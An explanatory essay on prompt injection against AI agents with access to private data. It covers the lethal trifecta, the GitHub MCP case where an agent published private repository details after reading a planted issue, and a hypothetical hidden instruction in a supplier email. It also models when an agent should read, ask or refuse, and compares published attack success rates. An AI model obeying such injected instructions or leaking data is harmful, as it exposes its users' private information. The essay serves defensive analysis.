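# How untrusted inputs raise the cost of an agent reading private data

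## What happens when an agent reads private data and untrusted text

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task by calling tools such as a browser, a mailbox or a file system. People give agents access to private data because much of the work they want done depends on it. The same agents also read web pages, incoming emails and shared documents, and anyone who can write such text can plant instructions in it. Prompt injection occurs when the model follows those instructions as if the user had given them. If the agent has access to private data, the attacker can then have it send that data out, which security engineers call exfiltration.

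Because of that risk, even opening a file requires a decision. The agent can read the file without asking, ask the user first, or refuse. The choice depends on how much harm a leak of the file would do and on whose text the agent has already read.

### How an agent works

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, defines an agent in its post *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026) as a model that directs its own work and tool use instead of following a fixed script. Unlike a chatbot, which answers and stops, an agent works in a loop. It plans, acts, looks at the result and adjusts the plan, then repeats these steps until it has finished or needs the user. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (Kim, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 128 papers, divides an agent's tools into those that retrieve information, by searching or opening a file, and those that change something,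 by sending an email or running a command.

The model produces only text, so an ordinary program around it, the harness, has to open files for it. Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes the process for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The harness combines standing instructions, descriptions of the available tools and the user's request into a prompt, and sends it to the model. The model returns either a final answer or a request for a tool call. If it requests a call, the harness runs it, appends the output to the prompt and sends the longer prompt to the model. One user message can set off hundreds of these rounds. When the user writes again, the harness sends the whole history with the new message.

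The context is all the text the model has before it when it chooses its next step, and a session is one run of an agent with one context. Tool results are added to the context and normally stay there. In Codex, each new prompt begins with an exact copy of the previous one, so a web page fetched in the third round is still present in the thirtieth unless the context grows too long. Codex then replaces the context with a shorter version of the conversation so far, which may still include some of the page's content.

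Someone can also stop a tool call at the harness, because it receives the model's request before the action happens. In its own apps, Anthropic lets users set each kind of action to always allowed, needs approval or blocked. A user might let Claude read the calendar freely but require approval before it sends an invitation.

### Why a stranger's text can act as an instruction

Most software keeps commands and data apart, and engineers know how to fix it when it doesn't. In SQL injection, the classic failure, an attacker types database commands into a field on a web page and the database runs them. Engineers can prevent this by writing queries so that the database engine cannot read the input as a command. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C argues that language models have no equivalent fix.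 A model predicts the next token, a word or piece of a word, from all the text so far, and nothing in that operation separates instructions from data. In his example, a recruiter uses a model to score CVs. A candidate hides a sentence in the CV telling the model to approve it for interview, and the model may do so. David C thinks it quite possible that nobody will ever eliminate the problem.

Developers try to separate instructions from other text by wrapping each stretch of text in markers that give its source (the system, the user, a tool, or the model's own reasoning) and training the model to give some sources more authority than others. The model should treat a tool's output as information, never as instructions. This separation works poorly, and *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) suggests the reason is that models judge who is speaking more by how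 the text sounds than by the markers.

The researchers took ordinary web text, wrapped identical passages in the markers of five different sources, and trained simple classifiers to tell from the model's internal activity which markers surrounded a passage. Since the passages were the same, the classifiers could learn only the effect of the markers. The researchers then applied them to a short conversation about gardening, all of it wrapped in the markers for user text. For the parts written in the style of a model's private reasoning, the classifiers still gave an average probability of 85% to reasoning and only 2% to user text. That was one small open model, gpt-oss-20b, but style also outweighed the markers in the other models they measured. The effect also appeared in behaviour. Across 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, the success rate rose from 2% where the confusion about source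 was weakest to 70% where it was strongest. On this account, a command hidden in a web page works because it reads like something a user would type.

Training a model to spot injections helps. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) reports that most of the attacks on ChatGPT known to the company fail because the model refuses. Ye and colleagues suspect that such refusals depend on memorized attack patterns, which would leave models weak against new attacks. One of OpenAI's own examples is consistent with this. In 2025, outside researchers wrote an email that looked like a routine follow-up to a meeting about restructuring and asked the assistant to submit an employee's name and address to a "compliance validation system". It worked half the time in testing. The email contained none of the crude phrases that a filter would look for, such as an order to ignore earlier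 instructions.

Prompt injection differs from jailbreaking, in which a user tries to misuse a model. Simon Willison, the developer who coined the term prompt injection, complains in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025) that many people now use it for tricking a chatbot into giving out a recipe for napalm, which he calls jailbreaking and treats as a separate problem. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* makes the same distinction, since it attributes the misleading text to a third party who is neither the user nor the AI. Usage does vary, and Kim and colleagues call an injection direct when the instructions arrive through the user's input and indirect when they are in outside content. The distinction matters for private data because asking the user to approve an action protects nobody when the user is the attacker, but it can help against an injection, where the user is the victim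 and has every reason to refuse the theft, provided that the question makes the theft visible.

Security engineers call the general pattern the confused deputy, after Hardy's 1988 paper *The Confused Deputy*. In Hardy's story, a compiler had permission to write in a system directory and also wrote to any file its users named. When a user named the billing file in that directory, the compiler overwrote the company's billing records. David C calls a language model an "inherently confusable deputy". He argues that engineers can repair a compiler, but with a model they can only reduce the chance of an attack and limit what it can reach.

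### The lethal trifecta

In June 2025 Willison used the term "lethal trifecta" for the combination that lets an attacker exploit this weakness to steal data. An agent has the trifecta when it can access private data, is exposed to untrusted content and can communicate with the outside. Untrusted content is any text or image that someone other than the user or the operator could have written or altered. Besides email, an agent can send out information in the address of any web request, including one made by loading an image or by the user clicking a link. A tool meant only for retrieving pages can therefore also send data out.

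In his example, an attacker sends an email addressed to "Simon's assistant", claiming that Simon wants his password reset emails forwarded to a certain address and then deleted from his inbox. The email has no effect until the user asks for a summary of the morning's mail and the harness adds the new messages to the context. The model then has requests from both the user and the attacker, and it can't reliably tell which has authority. If it follows the attacker's, it requests a search for password resets, and the harness runs the search and adds the private reset emails to the context. The model then makes further calls to forward the emails and delete the originals, which leaves the user little to notice. The attacker can use a working reset link to take over the account it belongs to.

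The theft needs every part of the trifecta. Without the attacker's email, the model would not search for resets. Without access to older mail, it would have nothing to take, and without a way to send, it could not get the stolen text out. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns this into a design rule, under which a session may combine at most two of three properties closely related to the trifecta unless a human supervises it. OpenAI uses a simpler model, in which an attacker needs a source (a way to influence the agent) and a sink (a capability that becomes dangerous in the wrong context). The agent's reading of private data comes between the two and determines what it can leak if hijacked.

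Counting tools such as a mailbox, a browser and a file store is a misleading way to look for the trifecta, as a case from May 2025 shows. The Model Context Protocol, or MCP, is an open standard for connecting models to outside tools and data, and GitHub, the site where programmers store and share code, offers an official MCP server. Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025) describes how two researchers at that security company used the server to steal private data from a demonstration account. The account had a public repository containing a Pacman game and several private repositories. Anyone on GitHub can file an issue, normally a bug report, on a public repository, and the researchers filed one. In it, according to the text reproduced in Willison's own *GitHub MCP Exploited*, they complained that the project's author was not widely recognised, asked for a chapter about the author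 and a list of all the author's other repositories, and added that the author "does not care about privacy".

The user then asked Claude 4 Opus, at the time a very recent model, to look at the open issues. The agent read the planted issue, pulled data from the private repositories into its context, and published it in a pull request, a proposed code change that everyone can see. The pull request revealed the names of private projects, the user's plan to move to South America and the user's salary. A single connector had supplied the private data, the untrusted content and the means to publish. Invariant Labs stress that the server's code had no flaw for GitHub to patch, because every tool worked as intended. They also note that Claude Desktop asks for confirmation of each tool call by default, but that many users choose "Always Allow" and stop checking. This was a demonstration on a model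 from 2025, so it doesn't establish how often the same attack would work on current models. It remains useful because it shows that an agent can leak private data using only permitted actions.

An inbox holds both private data and untrusted text. Meta gives the example of an imaginary assistant called Email-Bot, which must read whatever strangers send, including spam, to summarise new mail, and must read the user's existing correspondence in the same inbox to give useful context. A calendar that accepts outside invitations also holds both, as The Hacker News' *Google Gemini Prompt Injection Flaw Exposed Private Calendar Data via Malicious Invites* (2026) illustrates. Sorting sources into safe and unsafe ones therefore does little to help, because reading the inbox once can bring in both private data and an instruction to steal it.

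The danger does not depend on whether the agent reads the private data or the untrusted text first. If it reads a private file and later reads a stranger's text, both end up in the same context, so an instruction planted in the text can direct the agent to use data it has already read.

### The supplier quotes

A company might ask its assistant to compare three quotes for the same order. Two are on suppliers' web pages, and the third came by email from a firm the company has never dealt with. The assistant can browse the web, read and send email, and open the company's files. After drawing up the comparison, its planned next step is to open the company's bank statements to see which offers the company can afford. The user never mentioned the statements, but a careful human assistant might well have thought to check them.

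The request looks harmless and probably is, but the context holds text from three outsiders, any of whom could have planted an instruction in it. For example, the email might contain an instruction, invisible to a human reader, to confirm the buyer's available funds in the reply. That instruction may be the reason the model requests the statements. Or the model may request them for the user's sake, then follow the instruction and include the balance when it replies to the supplier. The harness can't distinguish either case from the honest one, because all three begin with a request to open the same file. The supplier could use the balance to judge how far to hold out on price, and the statements also list whom the company pays and how much.

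The same request would carry much less risk in a session where the agent had read only the user's own words. The model could still make a mistake, but no outsider would have had the chance to steer it. How sensitive must a file be before an agent that has read untrusted text should stop and ask the user?

Suppose the company has sorted its data into sensitivity tiers by how much harm disclosure would do. Published price lists are at the bottom, followed by supplier contracts, then bank statements, with payroll records at the top. The ask threshold is the lowest tier at which the agent must ask before reading. In a clean session, the company might set it at payroll, and the assistant would open the bank statements without asking. After the assistant reads the three quotes, which are untrusted content, the threshold falls, say to supplier contracts, and the assistant has to ask before opening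 the statements. A lower threshold is stricter because the assistant must ask before reading more of the company's data.

Kim and colleagues treat the trustworthiness of an agent's inputs and the sensitivity of the data it can reach as separate dimensions of its design. A moving ask threshold connects the two, unlike a permission fixed once for each kind of action. After the agent reads untrusted text, the threshold drops, and the agent asks the user before reading less sensitive data too. This is in line with a principle that David C takes from an online exchange between Willison and Baibhav Bista: when a model processes information from some party, its privileges should drop to those of that party. Applied strictly, the principle would stop the task. A supplier has no right to see the company's bank statements, so an assistant that had read the supplier's email could not open them either,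 even if the user wanted it to. The ask threshold is milder, since the user can still allow the read. But if it dropped to its lowest level in every session that had touched the web, the assistant would ask about every price list. Anthropic observes that users sometimes tune out repeated prompts, so they might be ignoring them by the time the assistant asked about the bank statements.

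## How untrusted text changes the expected cost of a read

How far the ask threshold should fall depends on how much more likely a leak has become, how much asking burdens the user, and how often asking stops a theft. A small model can combine these factors. It compares the expected value of reading a file silently, asking first, and refusing, and gives the file sensitivity at which the best choice changes.

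### The chance of a leak

Let q be the probability that the read ends in a leak. It isn't zero even in a clean session, because the model may attach the wrong file or write to the wrong person. Call that baseline q0. Untrusted text opens a second route: the text contains an attack (with probability a), the model obeys it (o), and the data gets out (x). So

q = q0 + a·o·x

Here o is the chance that the model obeys an attack if there is one, and x is the chance that data gets out if the model obeys. Without untrusted content, a is zero, and without an outbound channel, x is zero. In either case the expected cost falls to the baseline, which is consistent with the lethal trifecta, where the danger requires both of these along with access to private data.

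Adding the two routes slightly overstates the risk, since a session could leak by both. *Fuzzy Multi-Level Security* (Cheng, Rohatgi and colleagues, 2007) corrects for the same overlap in estimating the risk of showing an employee a sensitive document. It combines the chance that the employee gives in to temptation, P1, and the chance of a slip of the tongue, P2, as P1 + P2 − P1P2. The matching correction here is to subtract q0·a·o·x, which is too small to matter when q0 is tiny.

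A company can make a larger error if it estimates o and x from separate tests. Suppose half of all attacks are crude. The model obeys 2% of them, and the data gets out in 10% of those cases. For the other half, written by skilled attackers, the figures are 18% and 90%. The averages are 10% and 50%, and multiplying them gives 5%. The true share of attacks that succeed is 8.2%, because the attackers who write convincing instructions are also better at getting the data out. *Some Limitations of “Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence”* (Cox, 2008) makes this criticism of a similar formula, which US planners used to set priorities for protecting infrastructure against terrorism.

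### When to read, ask or refuse

Let L be the loss if the data leaks, B the benefit of the read to the user, and c the cost of interrupting the user with a question, all in dollars. Call a read bad if it would end in a leak, and let h be the share of bad reads that asking stops. Assume for now that the user never refuses a harmless read.

Refusing brings no benefit and no loss, so its value is zero. Reading silently has the value

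B − q·L

Asking costs c every time. With probability q·h the user stops a bad read and so gets neither the benefit nor the leak. With probability q(1 − h) a bad read gets through anyway. The value of asking is therefore

B(1 − q·h) − q(1 − h)L − c

Asking beats reading silently when q·h·L is greater than q·h·B + c. In words, the loss that the question averts must exceed the benefit it gives up plus its own cost. Dividing by q·h gives the ask threshold in dollars:

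L > B + c/(q·h)

Refusing beats asking when the value of asking falls below zero, which happens when

L > (B(1 − q·h) − c)/(q(1 − h))

For small q, these two thresholds are close to c/(q·h) and (B − c)/(q(1 − h)). Both are inversely proportional to q, so text that makes a leak a thousand times more likely lowers both a thousandfold. The ratio of the upper threshold to the lower is h(B − c)/(c(1 − h)), which doesn't contain q. Untrusted text therefore shifts the range of sensitivity in which asking is best, while the range's proportional width depends on how good the question is and its cost.

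Treating a question as an option with its own expected value is an old idea in interface design. *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) describes LookOut, an assistant for Microsoft Outlook that read the email on the user's screen and estimated the probability that the user wanted to schedule something. It could do nothing, ask, or fill in an appointment. Horvitz assigned utilities to acting and not acting, both for a user who wanted the help and for one who didn't, and plotted expected utility against the probability. The lines for acting and not acting cross at a threshold. Asking has its own line, because a needless question is usually less annoying than a needless appointment, but a question before a wanted appointment wastes a little time. Adding this line gives two thresholds, one between doing nothing and asking and another between asking and acting. Both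 thresholds depend on the circumstances. If the user is in a hurry, for example, failing to help is worse, so LookOut should act at a lower probability.

Horvitz also let users type in the two thresholds directly, and pointed out that anyone who does so is implicitly assuming some set of utilities. A company that picks its threshold for asking by intuition does the same. If it asks before any read that could cost $10,000, and a question costs $1 and stops 89% of bad reads, it is implicitly assuming that about one such read in 9,000 would end in a leak.

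LookOut's users knew whether they wanted an appointment, so their answers settled whether to make one. Here, a user who sees a request to open the bank statements may not know that a supplier's email prompted it, which is why the model needs h.

Cheng and colleagues drew similar boundaries for access to secrets. They define risk as the probability of damage times its value, which is q·L here, and divide the scale into bands. The system allows access below a soft boundary, denies it above a hard boundary, and in between allows it with precautions, such as closer auditing or running the user's program in a sandbox. An employee can also have a risk budget, from which the system deducts the amount by which each access exceeds the soft boundary, so the budget caps the total in a way that a rule applied to one read at a time does not.

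### A worked example

The figures in this example are invented. A successful read is worth $5 to the user, a question costs $1, and asking stops 89% of bad reads. In a clean session, the probability q of a bad read is one in a million, so asking is better than reading without asking if a leak would cost more than about $1.12 million, and refusing is better than asking if it would cost more than about $36.4 million. For almost everything the agent might open, a leak would cost less than either amount.

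Suppose the agent then reads one web page, with a 2% chance that the page contains an attack, a 10% chance that the model follows it and a 50% chance that the data gets out. The chance of a leak is 0.02 × 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.001, which makes the baseline of one in a million negligible. The threshold for asking is now about $1,129, and the threshold for refusing is about $36,300.

Cheng and colleagues observe that the sensitivity tiers in a classification scheme typically stand for orders of magnitude of loss. If each tier represents ten times the loss of the one below, a thousandfold rise in q lowers the ask threshold by three tiers.

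Most sessions include more than one piece of outside text. If a session has n untrusted items and each independently has a chance a·o of taking control, the chance that at least one does is 1 − (1 − a·o)^n. Multiplying this by x and adding the baseline gives q for the whole session.

| Untrusted items read | q | Ask from | Refuse from |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.000001 | $1.12 million | $36.4 million |
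| 1 | 0.001 | $1,129 | $36,300 |
| 3 | 0.003 | $380 | $12,100 |
| 50 | 0.048 | $29 | $720 |

The third row covers a company comparing three supplier quotes. Suppose a leak of its supplier contracts would cost it $1,000, its bank statements $10,000 and its payroll records $2 million. In a clean session, the assistant would ask before reading only the payroll records. After reading the three quotes, it should ask before reading the contracts or bank statements and refuse to read the payroll records. A fourth quote would lower the refusal threshold to about $9,100, so the assistant should then refuse to read the bank statements too. The numbers behind these thresholds are invented and can't justify such a fine distinction, so a real policy would need coarser steps.

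Nobody has exact inputs to use instead. Cheng and colleagues accept this for their own model, and argue that every access policy is a guess about the future, whether or not it contains numbers. They ask the policy writer to rank accesses consistently by how likely misuse seems, assign probabilities that rise with the rank, and correct them with experience. The curve used to assign the probabilities matters a good deal. With their sample settings, the chance that someone cleared for level 5 gives in to temptation is 5.6% for a level 5 document, 27% for level 6 and nearly 100% for level 7. The same curve never falls below 4.7%, even for the most trusted person reading the least sensitive document, which is surely an accident of its shape.

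The formula for n items also assumes that the items are independent. If they aren't, the true chance of a takeover can be lower or higher than the formula gives. For fifty items at 0.2% each, it gives 9.5%. If the fifty are copies of one page, and the model always reacts to that page in the same way, the chance is 0.2%, the same as for one item. As long as each item's own chance really is 0.2%, the total can't exceed fifty times that, or 10%, however the items are related.

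That condition fails when an attacker learns from failures, because each new attempt is then more likely to succeed than the last. *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* (Aljumaily, Alseelawi and Alshabandar, 2026) simulated an agent whose defences let through 6.6% of single attacks. At that rate, at least one of 25 independent attempts would succeed about 82% of the time. A simulated attacker with up to 25 attempts always succeeded, because the simulation assumed that defences weaken with every attempt. The paper then tested two real models against fixed attacks, and the results for the larger one contradicted that assumption. The simulation therefore shows how much the formula can understate the risk if attackers improve in this way, but not how often they do.

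### When a question is not worth asking

Asking may not be the best choice at any sensitivity. At L = B/q, the expected loss from a silent read equals its benefit, so reading and refusing are equally good. A question should help most at this point, where it removes a share h of an expected loss of B. For small q, that is worth about h·B to the user. If c, the burden of asking, is more than h·B, asking is not the best choice here or at any other sensitivity. The exact condition for asking to be the best choice over some range of sensitivities is c < h·B(1 − q).

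Asking costs $1 and is worth $4.45 if h is 0.89, but only $0.68 if h is 0.136. At the lower h, with q = 0.001, asking beats a silent read only when the loss is above about $7,360 and beats refusal only when the loss is below about $4,630, so it is never the best option. The agent should then read without asking for losses up to $5,000 and refuse for larger ones.

Both values of h have some basis. In a test published by Anthropic and discussed by Willison (2026), 13.6% of human reviewers refused a dangerous command slipped in among routine requests, while an automatic checker would have blocked 89%. The test used commands, not reads of private data, but it suggests that 0.89 is too high for a human reviewer.

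If the read is worth $10 instead of $5, there is again a narrow range in which even a weak question, at 13.6%, is worth asking. Wrongful refusals make asking less worthwhile. If users turn down 2% of harmless reads, the rate that Aljumaily and colleagues assume, each question costs another ten cents on a $5 read. With h back at 0.89, this raises the ask threshold from $1,129 to about $1,240.

### Reads that the attacker asked for

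The formula includes the benefit B for every silent read, but a read has no benefit for the user if the assistant opens the bank statements only because of a hidden instruction. Removing B from those reads lowers the ask threshold from B + c/(q·h) to c/(q·h), or from $1,129 to $1,124 in the example.

The request itself matters much more, because it is evidence. Suppose that an honest assistant comparing quotes opens the bank statements in one session out of 20, and a hijacked one in every second session. These numbers are invented too. After one untrusted page, the chance that the model has been hijacked is 0.2%. Once it asks for the statements, Bayes' rule raises that chance to about 2%:

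(0.002 × 0.5)/(0.002 × 0.5 + 0.998 × 0.05) ≈ 0.02

With x still at 0.5, q is about ten times as high as before, and the ask threshold drops to roughly $114. If the user had told the assistant to check the statements, an honest assistant would open them every time, and the request would give no reason for suspicion. Horvitz's probabilities were also conditional on evidence, because LookOut estimated what the user wanted from the words of the message on the screen. An ask threshold that depends only on what the assistant has read in the session doesn't account for whether the user asked for the read.

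If the hidden instruction takes effect only after the assistant has read the data for a legitimate reason, the read is still fully useful and the request to read is no evidence of an attack. Any evidence would have to come later, when the assistant tries to send the reply.

### Attackers who look for the failing case

In September 2025 *The Economist* argued that people who build on language models should think like Victorian engineers, who made their bridges stronger than necessary because they couldn't rely on the quality of their iron. Willison agreed that unpredictable components call for tolerances, except in security. He argued that if 1% of attacks get through, an attacker will find one that does, so stopping 99% is a failing grade in application security. He had already said the same of products that advertise protection against 95% of attacks.

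Arithmetic partly supports him. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 63% over a hundred independent attempts and more than 99% over five hundred. A defender of expected cost could reply that the formula for n items already covers this. The more serious problem is that a, o and x depend on what the attacker does, and the attacker can study the defence first.

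*How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts* (Brown and Cox, 2011) gives an example in which multiplying probabilities by consequences leads a defender to spend badly. A terrorist can attack one of two ports. Everyone believes that an attack on the first would succeed with probability 30%, and on the second with probability 60%. A successful attack kills a million people. The defender can cut that to 100,000 at one port, or to 200,000 at each by splitting the budget. The calculation favors the second port, so the defender spends everything there. But suppose the attacker can find out in advance whether an attack on the second port would work. In the 40% of cases where it wouldn't, the attacker turns to the unprotected first port. Defending only the second port saves 540,000 lives on average, while splitting the budget saves 576,000. Brown and Cox conclude that this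 kind of calculation suits earthquakes and tornadoes, which strike at random, but not opponents who do research before they act.

An ask threshold has the same weakness. If attackers learn that an agent reads data without asking when its loss would cost less than $1,129, they have a reason to target data worth $1,000. The value of a then rises for the data that the threshold leaves unprotected. It also rises for files known to be valuable, so a single value of a for every tier will be too low for the top tier.

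Test results don't remove the difficulty. Willison also discusses an evaluation commissioned by Anthropic in which none of 720 injection attempts succeeded against its newest models. If future attacks were random draws from the same pool, that result would put o below about 0.4% with 95% confidence. But attackers don't choose attacks at random, and Willison asks for more independent confirmation. He doubts any such check would stop one attack, in which the instructions for running a software package's tests tell the agent to fetch a second package, which steals the data.

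*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), by researchers at Google, several universities and other companies, proposes treating the model the way an operating system treats an untrusted program. A model that resists attacks is welcome, but the system's security must not depend on that resistance. In the formula, this means assuming the worst case by setting both a and o to 1, so that any untrusted text contains an attack and the model obeys it. Then q depends only on the baseline and x.

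If no outbound channel is open, x is 0, and the agent can read whatever it could read in a clean session. If one is open, an attacker in full control will use it, so a leak is certain and x is 1. At q = 1, there is no range in which asking is the best choice, and the agent should refuse any read whose leak would do more harm than the read is worth. The expected-cost formula then reduces to a fixed rule: once untrusted text is in the session, either the outbound channels must be closed or private data must be kept out. Willison reaches the same rule without the formula. He holds that the only reliable defence is to remove one part of the trifecta, and that the outbound channel is generally the easiest to remove.

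Aljumaily and colleagues also simulated this worst case, with a model that obeys every injected instruction and keeps trying. Defences inside the prompt and detectors that look for injections gave no protection. A strict program outside the model allowed only actions belonging to the user's task and stopped confidential data from leaving. It still let at least one unauthorised action through in 23% of episodes, but never a severe one. The researchers then added human approval, and required it for less severe actions once the session had read untrusted text. Average harm fell from 0.69 to 0.26 on a ten-point scale. When approval was the only defence, the model repeated its requests until the reviewer mistakenly approved one. The reviewer was also simulated, so these figures illustrate the logic and don't measure how real people behave, but they suggest that a moving threshold for asking approval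 works best behind a fixed rule.

Cheng and colleagues wanted organisations to take calculated risks, but they didn't extend this freedom to software. In the IBM system for which they built their model, employees could use a risk budget to see documents above their clearance. A fixed rule stopped ordinary programs from reading data above their own level or passing data to a lower one, because a rogue or faulty program might give it to someone with no right to see it. An AI agent does an employee's work, but it is a program that a stranger's email can turn rogue.

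Expected cost is still the better guide in many everyday cases. It suits attacks that are scattered widely rather than aimed at one victim, and losses the user can absorb and repair. It also takes into account the value of the task. The fixed rule would stop the assistant from opening the supplier contracts while it can send email, even if a leak were very unlikely and the comparison were useless without the contracts.

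The worst case is more appropriate when an attacker has a reason to target this user or can practise privately on the same model until an attack works, or when one leak would be ruinous. It also suits the company that supplies the agent better than a single user. A one-in-a-thousand chance of a leak may be acceptable for one read, but a million such reads would produce about a thousand leaks, and an attack that works on one customer may work on all of them. David C, quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Raises Alarms Over Prompt Injection Attacks*, suggests that a language model may be the wrong tool for systems that can't tolerate the remaining risk.

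As a middle course, Brown and Cox recommend that a defender who can't settle on one probability list those that the evidence leaves open and choose the action with the smallest expected loss under the worst of them. In this model the expected loss from reading or asking always grows with q, so this means using the highest q that the company can't rule out. Suppose the company trusts its estimates that 2% of outside pages contain an attack and that half of all hijacked sessions leak, but doesn't trust any measurement of how well the model resists attacks. It then sets o to 1 and keeps its other estimates. After one untrusted page q is 0.01, and the assistant starts asking at about $117 and refusing at about $3,600. It may ask to open the $1,000 contracts, but not the $10,000 bank statements. If the company then closes enough exits to lower x from 0.5 to 0.01, the assistant starts asking at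 about $5,600 and refusing at about $182,000. It can then open the contracts without asking, and it may ask to open the statements.

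## How often hidden instructions take control of an agent

In the formula for the chance of a leak, o is the probability that the model obeys an attack once the attack is in its context. Developers and outside testers now publish a good deal of data on this probability. They plant instructions in a web page, file or email, give the agent an ordinary task that makes it read them, and measure the attack success rate, which is the share of attempts that produce the attacker's intended result.

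That rate differs a little from o, because an attempt usually counts as a success only if the agent completes a harmful action, such as sending the data. If nothing in the test blocks that action, the rate is a fair estimate of o. But some products block suspicious outgoing actions, and then the rate combines o with x, the chance that data gets out. A designer who multiplies such a rate by a small x counts the effect of the blocking twice.

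### The Trajectory Labs evaluation

The lowest published figure is zero. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports it from an evaluation that Anthropic paid an outside company, Trajectory Labs, to run. Trajectory Labs tested the publicly available versions of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and OpenAI's Codex as of 17 July 2026. It ran 72 scenarios that Anthropic had not seen, ten times each. Outside the test, a successful attack would have done irreversible harm, such as leaking sensitive data or stealing money.

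Claude Code ran in auto mode, where automatic checks replace most requests for approval. Probes scan tool outputs and add a warning to the context if something looks like an injection. A classifier then reviews the model's tool calls and blocks those that look destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's environment. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5. Against GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, 42 attempts (5.83%) succeeded with Auto-review, in which a second model checks risky commands, and 137 (19.03%) succeeded with full access and no such check.

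Both agents used the same browser connection, built by Trajectory Labs, so the test left out the safeguards in the two companies' own Chrome extensions. Anthropic says the results measure the underlying model more than a complete product. OpenAI had also released a new version of Auto-review by the time Anthropic published the results.

The choice of attacks matters more. They were tuned against Claude Opus 4.7, an older model, and not against any of the models in the test. Even with the checks switched off, they succeeded against the newer Claude models only 0.09% of the time on average. If all three models ran every attempt, that is about two successes in 2,160. Auto mode had almost nothing left to stop, so its perfect score is little evidence of how well it would handle an attack that does fool the model.

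Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, tested the classifier more directly by inserting synthetic attacks into real coding sessions. The classifier missed 12% of them at first, and 7% after Anthropic strengthened it. The second figure covers both the attacks Apollo had shared with Anthropic and a set it had withheld. Anthropic points out that Apollo designed these attacks to find failures, so 7% isn't the miss rate in ordinary use. The result still suggests that an attack that reliably fooled the model would sometimes get past the classifier too.

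### What the system cards report

Anthropic's July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5, a report on the model's abilities and safety tests, includes a benchmark that the security company Gray Swan developed with the British and American government AI testing institutes and several AI developers. Contestants looked for attacks in 28 scenarios, and the benchmark keeps 1,130 that worked well across different models. Against Opus 5 without extra safeguards, attackers succeeded 0.2% of the time with a single attempt and 2.0% of the time within 15 attempts. The figures for its predecessor, Opus 4.8, were 0.5% and 5.5%. Against Meta's Muse Spark, the best model from another company, attackers succeeded within 15 attempts 16.5% of the time.

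OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports an attack success rate of 8.5% within 15 attempts against Astra with safeguards on. This is about four times the rate for Opus 5, but the two figures aren't directly comparable because OpenAI's comes from a larger set of 1,810 Gray Swan attacks, some of them more recent. The success rate against GPT-5.6 Sol was 20.0% on the set in Anthropic's card and 27.0% on the set in OpenAI's.

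OpenAI also tested Astra against GPT-Red, its own automated attacker, which succeeded in 0.21% of attempts. That figure probably makes Astra look more secure than it is, because Astra was trained against similar attacks. OpenAI had used GPT-Red to generate injections for training GPT-5.6, and it trained Astra with an extension of that method. Gray Swan's attacks succeeded 8.5% of the time when given 15 attempts, which implies an average success rate of at least about 0.6% per attempt, nearly three times GPT-Red's rate.

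Gray Swan has since started a public tracker that includes newer models. According to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, Google's Gemini 4 Argon and Gemini 4 Carbon did best. Within 15 attempts, attacks succeeded against Argon in 2.3% of cases and against Carbon in 2.5%, and Anthropic's models were only slightly less resistant. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, did far worse. Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL failed 94.3% of the time, and Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* gives a figure of 64.7% for Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro. Gray Swan says it pays for its public evaluations itself and controls the findings. It also supplies tests to Anthropic and OpenAI and developed 12 of the tracker's benchmarks with Nvidia, though Nvidia's poor result does little to suggest favouritism.

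Differences between tests can be as large as differences between models. GPT-5.6 Sol has been through enough of them to show this:

| Test of GPT-5.6 Sol | Source | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Gray Swan's smaller set, one attempt | Anthropic | 3.1% |
| GPT-Red, average per attempt | OpenAI | 3.77% |
| Trajectory Labs, with Auto-review | Anthropic | 5.83% |
| Trajectory Labs, full access | Anthropic | 19.03% |
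| Gray Swan's smaller set, within 15 attempts | Anthropic | 20.0% |
| Gray Swan's larger set, within 15 attempts | OpenAI | 27.0% |
| Simulated message board | OpenAI | 52% |

The message board test gave an agent a browsing task but no internet connection. The agent could still reach a board full of messages urging it to misbehave, for example by disclosing private information. OpenAI repeatedly revised the test to provoke bad behaviour, which helps explain the high figure. Astra read the same board and never followed the instructions.

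The ranking of models can also reverse from one test to another. Besides Sol, GPT-5.6 comes in two versions, Terra and Luna. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* gives GPT-Red's success rate as 3.32% against Terra and 2.94% against Luna, which was the most resistant of the three. Anthropic found Luna the least resistant to Gray Swan's attacks, with a success rate of 43.9% within 15 attempts, compared with 30.4% for Terra and 20.0% for Sol. A company that relied on one of these tests could choose the model that does worst on the other.

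### Attackers who adapt

A fixed set of attacks becomes a less useful test over time because the attacks were written against earlier models, and developers train new models to resist similar ones. A new model then scores well on the set, but a real attacker whose old tricks fail will try something else. In the Opus 5 card, Anthropic warns that fixed sets can give a false sense of security. The card cites *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr and colleagues, 2025), which found that stronger attacks, adapted to the specific defence, got past defences against both jailbreaks and prompt injections.

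The card therefore also reports on attackers that refine their attempts. One is Shade, an automated tool from Gray Swan, which made 200 attempts at each of 40 coding scenarios. When Opus 5 reasoned before acting and had no safeguards, only 0.56% of attempts succeeded, but at least one attempt succeeded in 13 of the 40 scenarios. With probes on, the success rate fell to 0.18%, and the number of scenarios with at least one success fell to 4. This test may still be too easy, because Shade had practised these scenarios only on earlier models.

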